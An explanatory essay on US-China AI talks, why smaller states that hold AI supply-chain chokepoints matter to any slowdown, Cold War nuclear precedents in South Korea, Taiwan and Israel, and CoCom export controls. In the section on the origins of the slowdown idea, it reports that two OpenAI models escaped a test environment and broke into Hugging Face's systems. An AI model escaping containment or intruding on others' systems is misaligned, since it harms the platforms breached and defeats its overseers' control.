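# Great-power AI agreements and the smaller states that hold key capabilities

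## What the great powers have agreed and what smaller states hold

The United States and China have the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) companies. In 2026 their governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to open a channel for serious incidents. They have not agreed on a slowdown, meaning a limit or pause in the development of more capable AI. A slowdown would be difficult in practice because much of what advanced AI needs comes from other countries or passes through them. Taiwan makes the processors and South Korea makes the memory. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) hosts large data centres, Singapore is a hub of the chip trade, and Israel has researchers and security software. These five states are small only compared with the two great powers. An agreement between Washington and Beijing, or within a club of countries led by one of them, would lose much of its value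 if any of the five continued the prohibited work or sold others the means to do it.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

U.S. and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, calls the meeting "a cautious but meaningful step". Two years later, at a summit in Beijing, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. Each government published the details in its own list of results when Xi paid a state visit to Washington in September 2026.

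The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list is *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published by Xinhua, the state news agency. Both include a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. The wording differs, and the news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both passages. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". In the Chinese version, the two sides "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026".

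"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Researchers use "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and the dialogue's name does not show that the two governments have agreed anything about ASI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports a White House statement that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and does not mention an agreement on the name.

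Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what notice each side would have to give the other. By mid-November there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The AI passages do not limit training, provide for inspections or mention any third country. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in remarks quoted by Stan that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

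Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 in Shenzhen on 19 November, speaking for about an hour on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described warm gestures alongside unresolved disputes over chips. Before the trip, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised expectations a little by saying the two sides expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

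Afterward, Trump and Xi mostly made statements. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a news report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

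The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC the day after the meeting that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", as a Reuters story published by AsiaOne put it (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work in practice. Even if both armies follow the rule, it covers only the use of AI in war and leaves companies free to build systems as capable as they can.

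In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. American rules intended to serve competition with China therefore already extended to third countries during the talks. According to AsiaOne, Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December in Miami, where they would discuss tariffs.

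### Where the idea of a slowdown comes from

Much of the current interest in a slowdown goes back to "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" progress later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They were particularly worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

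The statement appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan also explains why competitors would turn to a government. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals, so the companies want an outside party that can check the slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Countries face the same problem, because two great powers that slow down together may lose ground to a third country or to a company that moves there.

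How much a slowdown would burden smaller states depends on what it limits, which the signers left open. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the statement's claims and found empirical support for the first, that companies are close to automating AI research. It judged the claims about serious risk, and about pacing as the right response, harder to measure. Under IFP's own version of pacing, governments would first set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, incentives would steer its computing power and staff towards safety work or spreading existing AI more widely. Progress might still be much faster than it is today.

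A rule of that kind concerns a handful of laboratories and would hardly affect a chip factory in Taiwan, whereas a cap on the world's total computing power for AI would affect all five smaller states. IFP proposes no such cap, but its 23 recommendations include tighter controls on the chipmaking equipment of American allies and using the US-Chinese dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Even a modest version of pacing therefore depends on countries outside the talks.

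### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Making one begins with designing a processor that can do very many simple calculations at once. American companies, above all Nvidia, lead in designing these processors, and Huawei designs them in China. A factory then has to turn the design files into a physical chip.

Chipmakers form circuits by lithography, in which a machine uses light to project the circuit's pattern onto a disc of silicon. The factory repeats this for each layer, with etching and coating in between. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. Such a step is a chokepoint because so few firms can perform it that whoever controls those firms controls the product.

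Even with the machines, making a modern chip takes hundreds of further operations, and a small error in any of them can ruin it. Nvidia and most other designers therefore send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The most important foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI processors.

AI processors need a fast supply of data, so they sit beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips with very many connections. Two of the three main producers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American.

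Companies route many orders for chips and servers through Singapore, a trading hub, so the country on the invoice may not be the one where the chips end up. American and Chinese experts are also both willing to meet there.

Buyers install the processors in data centres, which also need networking equipment, cooling and a very large supply of electricity. Developers use the resulting computing power, usually called compute, to train and run models. The UAE offers energy, capital and land for some of the largest sites outside the two great powers, and equips them with American chips.

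Researchers then design the model, choose the data and start the training run, which can use many thousands of processors for months. Israel has a large number of these researchers for its size, and many of them work in the research centres of foreign companies.

Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights file can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model therefore needs security software to keep intruders out, which is another field in which Israel is strong.

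A country that controls one of these steps can undermine an agreement by hosting a forbidden project or supplying one elsewhere, even if it lacks the means to build a frontier model alone. Knowledge is harder to monitor than equipment. Inspectors can count lithography machines and large data centres, which are hard to hide and slow to build, but model weights can be sent abroad in hours and researchers can move to another country.

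### Why a treaty does not bind a third state

If Washington and Beijing went beyond dialogue and signed a treaty capping the size of training runs, the UAE would have no legal duty to respect the cap. The general rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China has joined it. The United States has signed but never ratified it, though American governments have accepted much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law.

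Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning one that is not a party to the treaty, without that state's consent. Article 35 adds two conditions for an obligation: the parties must intend to create it, and the third state must expressly accept it in writing. Silence or years of compliance are not enough. Rights are easier to create, because under Article 36 a state is presumed to assent to a benefit unless it indicates otherwise. A treaty could therefore offer non-parties a right, such as buying chips for civilian use, and set conditions for exercising it.

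Under Article 37, once a third state has accepted an obligation, the parties may change or revoke it only with that state's consent, unless they had agreed otherwise. This could be awkward for AI, where a cap on training might need revision every year as methods improve. Two great powers could quickly agree on a new cap, but a smaller state that had accepted the old one in writing could insist that they get its consent first.

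Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule will come to bind outside states as customary law. This can happen if enough states follow the rule and regard it as law, but it usually takes years, and a state that has objected from the start can generally claim exemption. Customary law is therefore an unreliable way to restrain a technology that changes within months.

The UN Security Council can bind states that never signed the underlying treaty, because UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. The Council used this power in 2004, when it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups. Agreement between the United States and China would remove two possible vetoes, but Britain, France and Russia could still block a resolution. Taiwan is not a UN member, so the legal position of the most important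 factories in the supply chain is uncertain.

### Four ways to restrain a state, and one condition

The law leaves the choice to the smaller state, so the great powers have to influence that choice. They can seek the state's consent, offer inducements, use its dependence on supplies or coerce it, and they often combine these methods.

Consent means that a state accepts a rule because it wants the rule to exist. Its government may fear an AI disaster as much as Washington or Beijing does, or may prefer a common limit to a race it cannot win. Consent takes less effort to maintain than any other form of restraint, but it can end with an election.

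An inducement is something the great powers offer that the state does not yet have, such as better chips, access to the strongest models, investment or military protection. A club can act as an inducement by keeping its benefits for members. Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries in the AI supply chain, is the existing example.

A supplier has leverage over a state that already uses something it cannot easily replace, because the supplier can withhold it. A data centre full of American processors, for example, needs spare parts, software updates and, after a few years, new processors. The usual way to withhold such things is an export control, which requires a licence before certain goods, software or knowledge can leave a country or reach a foreigner.

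Coercion goes beyond withholding and imposes a harm, through tariffs, financial sanctions, sabotage or military attack. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if one side obtained it through an unlawful threat or use of force. The states that negotiated the convention condemned economic pressure in a separate declaration but did not include it in the article.

A simple condition puts the four on one scale. A state stays inside an agreement when

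A + pS > G

where A is the value of the access it would lose by leaving, p is the chance that the great powers detect and punish the departure, S is the cost of the punishment, and G is the gain from going its own way. Inducement and dependence on supply both work through A, the first by adding benefits and the second because existing ones are hard to replace. Coercion works through p and S. Consent shows up mainly as a low G, since a government that believes the forbidden work to be dangerous expects to gain less from it.

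This example uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. A state values the access to chips and models that it gets through the agreement at 40. It would lose 100 if punished for leaving, and it puts the chance of punishment at 0.3. Hosting a forbidden training run would bring it 60. By leaving, it would expect to lose 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 70, which is more than it would gain, so it stays in the agreement. If it then finds another supplier for half of what it needs, the value of its access through the agreement falls to 20. Its expected loss drops to 50 and it leaves, even though the treaty and the penalties haven't changed. To keep it in, the great powers would have to raise the chance of punishment above 0.4 or offer something new.

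The calculation assumes that a state loses its access as soon as it goes its own way. That fits an open refusal, but a state that joins and then cheats keeps its access until somebody catches it, so the condition becomes p(A + S) > G. With the original numbers, the left side is 0.3 × 140 = 42, well below 60. The same state that would not dare to leave openly therefore has good reason to cheat in secret. Only a chance of punishment above about 0.43 would deter it, which makes verification more important than it is in the simple form of the calculation.

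No government has such figures, and cabinet members rarely agree about them. The condition is useful mainly for showing which quantity a policy is meant to change. It also shows a weakness in the great powers' position, because p is the chance that they discover a violation multiplied by the chance that they then act on it. A 60 per cent chance of discovery and a 50 per cent chance of action give the 0.3 used in the example. The great powers lose little by punishing a state that sells little they need. Cutting off Taiwan or South Korea, however, would also cut off the great powers' own supply of processors or memory, and Taipei and Seoul know this when they estimate how likely Washington or Beijing is to carry out a threat.

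## How the United States stopped two nuclear programmes and tolerated a third

South Korea, Taiwan and Israel each sought nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, while depending on the United States for arms, technology or protection. The United States got South Korea and Taiwan to stop but tolerated Israel's programme. These cases are the closest precedents for great powers restraining these states, and they concern a technology that, like AI, has both civilian and military uses. But the great powers of the time, the United States and the Soviet Union, needed far less from the three states than the United States and China now need from Taiwan's factories.

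### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Plutonium forms in the fuel of an ordinary uranium reactor, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Separating it chemically from the spent fuel is called reprocessing. A reprocessing plant uses much the same equipment whether it is recovering fuel for power stations or supplying material for bombs.

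The United States at first spread nuclear technology on purpose. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, it shared reactors and fuel with countries that promised to use them peacefully. France and China then built their own bombs. According to *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024), American officials concluded that separate agreements with each recipient were not enough and turned to the Soviet Union for help in writing a general rule.

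In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to a disarmament conference in Geneva, and the treaty opened for signature the next year. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them. Every other state that joined promised never to acquire any and accepted safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, the members without weapons kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

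The treaty's terms were unequal. French officials complained that it was a façade behind which Washington and Moscow kept control of nuclear weapons, and neither France nor China joined until 1992. Like other treaties, it bound only the states that joined it. South Korea signed in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1975, and Israel never joined, so both had to be persuaded separately.

### South Korea and the French plant

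President Park Chung-hee began to doubt American protection when the Nixon administration decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American soldiers in South Korea. According to historical research cited by Burr (2017) in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, this withdrawal was a major cause of Park's decision to seek a bomb. In December 1974 Park authorised work on a weapon design within a secret programme called Project 890. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, describe the programme using a declassified Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) report. About fifty people worked on warheads but quarrelled and made little progress, while a missile team grew to more than 250.

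The project had no source of plutonium. South Korea's nuclear agreement with the United States barred it from reprocessing American fuel without US consent, so officials looked to other suppliers. They talked with Canada about a reactor that could run on natural uranium, and in April 1975 they signed a contract with the French company SGN for a pilot reprocessing plant.

American officials worked out the plan from conversations and attempted purchases. They were alert because India had exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. In July 1974 the embassy in Seoul had only a "visceral feeling" that defence planners wanted the bomb. By November, intelligence officers had learned that Park had told Korean journalists about an order to build bombs by 1977, and a French diplomat had confirmed that France was negotiating to sell the plant. The National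 Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions* (2017) credits a CIA officer, Richard Lawless, with discovering the secret programme in early 1975.

The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked the South Korean government to cancel the plant, and it refused in September 1975 and again in October. Its ministers insisted that the plant was for study and asked why the United States let Japan buy a much larger one. Between the two refusals, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll told the South Korean ambassador that a year of continuous operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium. That is enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. According to Burr, the ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating", but his government did not change its position.

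Habib and Lord (1975), two senior State Department officials, suspected that the refusal was partly a bluff. In *Korean Reprocessing*, they advised Secretary of State Henry Kissinger to warn Seoul that if it kept refusing, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for the Kori-2 power reactor. To limit the pressure, they proposed that the United States honour its existing fuel contracts, leave some private nuclear trade alone and make no threat to the alliance.

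Habib and Lord acknowledged that American leverage was weaker wherever South Korea could buy from someone else. In the condition set out earlier, A + pS > G, a rival supplier lowers A, the value of the access a state would lose. Washington therefore spent much of its effort on France and Canada. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff reported to Kissinger in 1975 that French officials did not object to cancellation so long as someone reimbursed their company for about $4 million in costs. The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted American technology and good relations with Washington, but he could not openly break the contract without a fight with the Gaullists in his own government. He asked President Gerald Ford to make South Korea withdraw, and delayed approval in the meantime.

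In December an SGN representative told a South Korean official that the French president was holding the project back. Canada was also postponing the agreement for its reactor. Choi and Lee conclude that Seoul gave up the plant when it became clear that France would not deliver it. They attribute less of the result to American threats than earlier histories did, because in their account the threats became effective only once the alternative had gone.

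Washington also had something to offer, but it withheld the details. The State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), a telegram to Sneider, promised talks on civilian projects such as a reactor fuel factory if Park cancelled the reprocessing plant. Sneider was to secure the cancellation first, because officials feared that Seoul would otherwise use the talks to demand more while the plant was merely "deferred". On 14 January 1976 the deputy prime minister, Nam, told Sneider that his government had come a long way but needed more time. Sneider refused further talks before a decision, according to a cable from the State Department (1976). Nam was especially worried that Canada would let a signing deadline of 26 January pass. Seoul cancelled the French contract that month. Kissinger and the Canadian foreign minister agreed that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according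 to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

Project 890 itself continued until Park suspended it in December 1976. By then American officials had told South Korean leaders that the project endangered the alliance, a threat that Habib and Lord had ruled out a year earlier. Hayes and Moon give at least as much weight to reassurance as to this threat. American commanders had revised their war plans in ways that impressed Park, and in August 1976 the United States sent bombers and warships towards North Korea after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers. The CIA thought that poor progress had also made the project easier to stop.

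Cancelling the plant did not remove South Korea's reasons for wanting the bomb, as Lodal and Elliott had warned in 1975. President Jimmy Carter ordered American nuclear weapons and an infantry division out of the country in January 1977, and South Korea restarted its missile programme that September. Researchers continued some permitted work to preserve the option of a bomb, although in 1978 the CIA found no evidence that they were currently designing one.

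### Taiwan and the informant

Taiwan's government wanted a deterrent against China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964. In 1967 the defence ministry proposed a plan to produce plutonium, but the physicist Ta-you Wu, who advised President Chiang Kai-shek, opposed it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. The military persisted, and Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model that later produced the plutonium for India's test, and looked abroad for a reprocessing plant.

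In 1972 American intelligence officers estimated that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. They doubted that it would test or stockpile one, since it could not risk its relationship with the United States. A bomb might also provoke an attack from China. Washington had another reason for concern, because Nixon had just begun to repair relations with Beijing and a Taiwanese bomb could have wrecked that effort.

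*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) documents a cycle of American pressure, Taiwanese promises and new suspicions. In 1973 an American team warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and the foreign minister replied that Taiwan had dropped its plans for a reprocessing plant. In 1976 embassy reports and an IAEA official's discoveries pointed to secret reprocessing work at Taiwan's Institute for Nuclear Energy Research. The American ambassador raised this with Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, who promised to stop the work and offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear programme.

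Within months, inspectors found more suspicious activity at the institute. In April 1977 Chiang accepted an American demand to redirect the institute's research towards power generation. In 1978 another American team found signs of secret uranium enrichment, and Chiang gave a new assurance. He complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

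The United States could do this because Taiwan depended on it for defence and had few other friends. Inspections continued even though most governments no longer recognised Taiwan as a state. Few governments have given another country so much access to their laboratories, yet in the 1980s scientists at the institute resumed secret work on separating plutonium. The CIA had recruited informants there, including the deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, who disappeared with his family in January 1988. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* describes how Chang passed intelligence on the programme to the United States before defecting.

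American officials then visited the compound and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Nobody had yet separated any plutonium there. The United States insisted that Taiwan dismantle the room, close the research reactor and sign a new promise not to do weapons research. By March Taiwan had stopped building the secret plant and shut down the reactor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

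In the condition, S was large throughout because Taiwan could hardly survive without American support, but p, the chance that the United States would find out and act, was uncertain. The scientists were willing to try again after repeated confrontations, which suggests that some people in Taiwan thought they could keep the work secret, but Chang's information made that impossible.

### Israel and the reactor at Dimona

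Israel began building a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help in the late 1950s. American intelligence officers identified the site in 1960, and the prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, said publicly that it served peaceful purposes. President John F. Kennedy wanted Americans to check, and in 1963 he exchanged letters about inspections with Ben-Gurion and the next prime minister, Levi Eshkol. The National Security Archive calls this dispute "the Battle of the Letters". Kennedy warned that American support for Israel could suffer if the United States could not obtain reliable information about the reactor.

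American inspections and warnings did not shut down Israel's nuclear programme. Israel has never joined the NPT or announced that it has nuclear weapons, though almost all specialists believe it does. Other governments can tolerate the weapons more easily than if Israel declared them openly. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) titled their article on American policy towards Israel, South Africa and Pakistan *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, a phrase for weapons that a country has but does not display. In the mid-1970s the United States even pledged civilian nuclear assistance to Israel, but never delivered it.

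Israel differed from South Korea and Taiwan in several ways, so it is hard to say what decided the outcome. It had obtained its main facility before the NPT existed, when France was still a willing supplier. It had no American garrison or formal defence treaty to lose. It also had strong support in the American Congress, so punishing it severely would have hurt a president politically. By the time Washington pressed hard, A was smaller than in the Asian cases and the threat of S was less believable.

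### Why each great power restrained its own side

Pressuring an ally causes resentment, and the ally may look elsewhere for protection or technology. Keeping the ally from getting a bomb also seems to help the rival power, which would otherwise face one more nuclear threat. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, offer an explanation of why the great powers pressured their allies anyway.

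The superpowers' arrangement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons has been compared to a cartel, in which companies that would gain by undercutting one another agree not to. Washington and Moscow had learned that a nuclear ally becomes harder to lead. France had pursued its own policies within the Western alliance, and China had turned against the Soviet Union. Each power therefore had reason to keep its own clients from acquiring the bomb, provided the other did the same. If only one restrained its clients, they would face nuclear-armed neighbours and would demand either weapons or more protection.

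A cartel of this kind cannot coerce everyone, because punishing dozens of governments at once would be too great a burden. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that most states have to comply because the bargain suits them. Most stay in because they get civilian technology and the assurance that their neighbours will also remain without nuclear weapons, so the great powers can concentrate on the few that refuse. In their account, coercing those few also keeps the other states in, since holdouts left alone would frighten their neighbours into leaving. Consent, in turn, keeps the number of holdouts small enough to coerce.

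Lodal and Elliott used part of this reasoning in a second version of their 1975 memorandum on South Korea. They told Kissinger that North Korea "would certainly press its allies for a similar capability" if the South began a reprocessing plant. Failure to restrain Seoul would therefore have created a problem for Moscow and Beijing, and later for Washington again. The United States and the Soviet Union also both belonged to the new group of nuclear suppliers, where they worked on common limits for sensitive exports.

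Coe and Vaynman find support for their theory in data on how the great powers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the NPT. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, although earlier studies had found little effect.

Israel fits this argument poorly, because it was a close partner of the United States and stayed outside the treaty, yet Washington did not force it to join. One defence is that Israel's programme was well advanced before the two powers had agreed on a rule, so there was not yet a cartel to enforce. Another is that the understanding between the great powers survived Israel's exception, since Moscow did not respond by giving nuclear weapons to Egypt or Syria, which fought Israel with Soviet arms. A sceptic can reply that an explanation that allows so large an exception is hard to disprove, and that American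 domestic politics explains the Israeli case more simply. Both views can be right, since a general pattern can hold while domestic politics decides a particular case.

The theory suggests that Washington and Beijing would not need to trust each other's goodwill to make an AI agreement work, if each believed that restraining the states close to it would bring the same restraint in return. But the Cold War powers each had many clients to restrain, whereas South Korea, Taiwan and Israel are all on the American side today. The United States would do most of the enforcing, and China would have to offer something else of similar value, such as limits on its own laboratories. An exception would also be more dangerous than it has been with nuclear weapons. Nine states now have nuclear weapons and none has used them in war since 1945, but a single developer of uncontrolled ASI might defeat the purpose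 of a slowdown.

### When the threat of sanctions worked

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the record of sanctions looks worse than it is because the successes leave no sanctions to observe. A government that expects a heavy penalty it could not withstand never starts a nuclear programme. The governments that go ahead are those with the strongest motives or the least to lose. Sanctions therefore fall mostly on the states they are least likely to sway, such as Pakistan and North Korea, which built the bomb regardless.

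Suppose ten governments want a bomb, and the threat of sanctions persuades eight of them not to start. The other two start anyway and continue despite the sanctions. Counting only imposed sanctions would show two attempts and no successes, even though the policy prevented eight of the ten programmes.

Miller dates the change to the late 1970s, when Congress wrote penalties into law and the United States began to apply them regularly. Since then, sanctions have deterred states from starting new programmes but have not halted those already under way. Julia MacDonald, a reviewer of Miller's later book quoted in H-Diplo/ISSF's *ISSF Roundtable 11-9*, found this emphasis on sanctions convincing and well supported.

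South Korea and Taiwan both had programmes when Washington intervened, which seems to contradict the finding. But both gave way when Washington threatened to withdraw its help, before it had to do so, and neither had yet produced plutonium for a weapon. Taiwan's 1988 shutdown is harder to reconcile with the finding, because it came after a decade of American sanctions laws and ended a project that was already running. By then the project was no longer secret, so Taiwan's leaders had little to gain from holding out. Pressure can evidently stop work in progress if the state is very dependent and the work is at an early stage.

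These states were vulnerable partly because of their civilian nuclear industries. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that countries with nuclear power are no more likely to seek or obtain nuclear weapons than countries without it. Power programmes attract monitoring that can expose military work, and they give the country more to lose. In South Korea, for example, the credits for Kori-2 and the Canadian reactor sale gave outsiders leverage over Seoul that they would not have had over a country with no nuclear ambitions.

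If AI works the same way, a state that fills its data centres with imported processors becomes more capable but easier to restrain. Penalties would also need to be in place before a state starts building a forbidden project, because a government that has already spent the money has more reason to finish. The promised benefits have to be believable too, because a state that expects new demands after each concession has little reason to make the first one. Miller (2019) recommends that relief from sanctions follow a bargain promptly and bring real commercial gains, and that governments not withhold it over unrelated disputes.

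### How far the comparison carries over to AI

A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of a rare metal that only specialised plants can separate and that inspectors can weigh, whereas progress in AI can come from an idea short enough to send in an email.

In South Korea and Taiwan, Washington concentrated on equipment rather than on what the scientists knew, which was of little military use without it. Burr records that Myron Kratzer, a State Department official, told a South Korean visitor in 1975 that the problem was a "plutonium facility physically present" in the country, not the quality of the safeguards. Large data centres could be the equivalent target for as long as frontier training needs them. The early warnings about the nuclear programmes came largely from diplomats, suppliers and informants, who could also notice a secret AI project. The comparison weakens as training methods improve,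 because a given result then takes fewer processors and a smaller building.

Plausible civilian uses can make it easier for a government to back down once a violation is discovered. Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that governments give way more readily when they can deny having broken the rules, because they avoid embarrassment at home. Seoul insisted to the end that its plant was for study, and Chiang denied any intention to build a bomb while accepting one restriction after another. A government caught hosting a forbidden training run could similarly say that it had misunderstood the customer's purpose and close the site, though the same ambiguity would have made the run harder to identify.

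A more serious difference is that companies expect enormous revenue from better AI, whereas nuclear weapons offer security but earn little. Even the trade in reprocessing plants was small. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French representative at the IAEA, remarked that there "wasn't much money" in it, and the $4 million that France wanted back would not pay for a modest data centre today. G is therefore likely to be much larger for AI, and companies as well as governments would lobby for it.

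The best explanation is that Washington separated the dangerous part of the nuclear industry from the profitable part. South Korea gave up one plant but kept its power reactors, and it later became a major exporter of nuclear technology. An AI agreement could likewise forbid the largest training runs while letting smaller states sell chips, host ordinary services and use existing models. Choi and Lee summarise a supporting argument by the political scientist Etel Solingen that governments whose economies depend on world markets lose more than they gain by breaking the rules. The separation would be harder to maintain in AI, however, because the next frontier model may be both the most dangerous product and the most profitable. It would probably hold best for a state that earns its money by supplying many customers, and worst for one that has staked its investment on a single frontier project.

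Ford also assured Seoul that American troops and tactical nuclear weapons would stay, so Park gave up a potential source of protection in exchange for an existing one. A treaty on AI could not easily provide a similar assurance. The United States and China could hardly offer Taiwan a joint guarantee, since China is the country Taiwan fears. Burr notes that authoritarian rule let Taiwan's leaders make nuclear decisions without regard to public opinion. Taiwan and South Korea are now democracies, and an elected government would find it harder to accept intrusive foreign inspections quietly.

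A partial reply is that the American guarantee to South Korea still exists, and that a state can value other kinds of access for similar reasons. If a state wants to build advanced AI mainly because it fears falling behind a neighbour, assured access to good models, together with a verified limit on everyone else, could lower G much as a guarantee did. The great powers should not use the loss of protection as the penalty. Park began his programme because he expected the Americans to leave, and Carter's withdrawal order in 1977 revived the same fear. A threat to withdraw protection raises S, but if the smaller state believes the threat, G rises too, because a government that expects to stand alone has more use for its own weapon.

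## How allies were brought into export controls, from CoCom to Dutch lithography

Washington's main task with South Korea and Taiwan was to stop them from buying sensitive equipment. Controlling exports to a rival power instead requires allied governments to stop their own companies from selling, and the companies lose revenue each time. The United States has asked this of its allies since the early Cold War. It worked through CoCom, a committee in Paris, until 1994, and now relies mostly on direct talks with the few countries whose companies make equipment that Chinese chip factories cannot replace. The Dutch company ASML matters most, and the long negotiation over its lithography machines is the best recent evidence of how much a friendly government will restrict its own companies' sales at Washington's request.

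### CoCom, a committee without a treaty

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in 1950. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members drew up lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, and agreed not to sell them to the Soviet bloc or China without the committee's approval.

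CoCom operated under an informal understanding among its members, not a treaty. Its discussions were confidential, and it could not punish anyone. Each government wrote the lists into its own law, issued its own licences and prosecuted its own exporters. Every member had to agree before the committee could add an item, remove one or approve an exception for a particular sale. The United States could therefore block another member's exception, but any member could block a new restriction it wanted.

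Congress tried to add a penalty with the Battle Act of 1951, which told the president to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. Western Europe badly needed the aid, but presidents used the law's exceptions rather than cut off allies the policy was meant to strengthen. CoCom members could also stop cooperating. During the Korean War they had adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, but Britain wanted more trade with China and announced in 1957 that it would drop the extra restrictions. Most other members followed, while the United States kept its own embargo until the 1970s.

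### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

CoCom relied on member governments to enforce its rules, which led to its worst scandal. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large computer-controlled milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could cut ship propellers with complex curves by moving the cutting tool in several directions at once. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, so the exporters' licence papers described the equipment as a simpler type. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad.

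More precisely shaped propeller blades make less noise, and the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines largely by listening for them. American officials said the machines had made the submarines much harder to detect, and some estimates of the cost of recovering the lost advantage ran to tens of billions of dollars. The size of the effect is doubtful, because Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived, and the Soviet navy had already learned from John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, how easily the United States could track its submarines.

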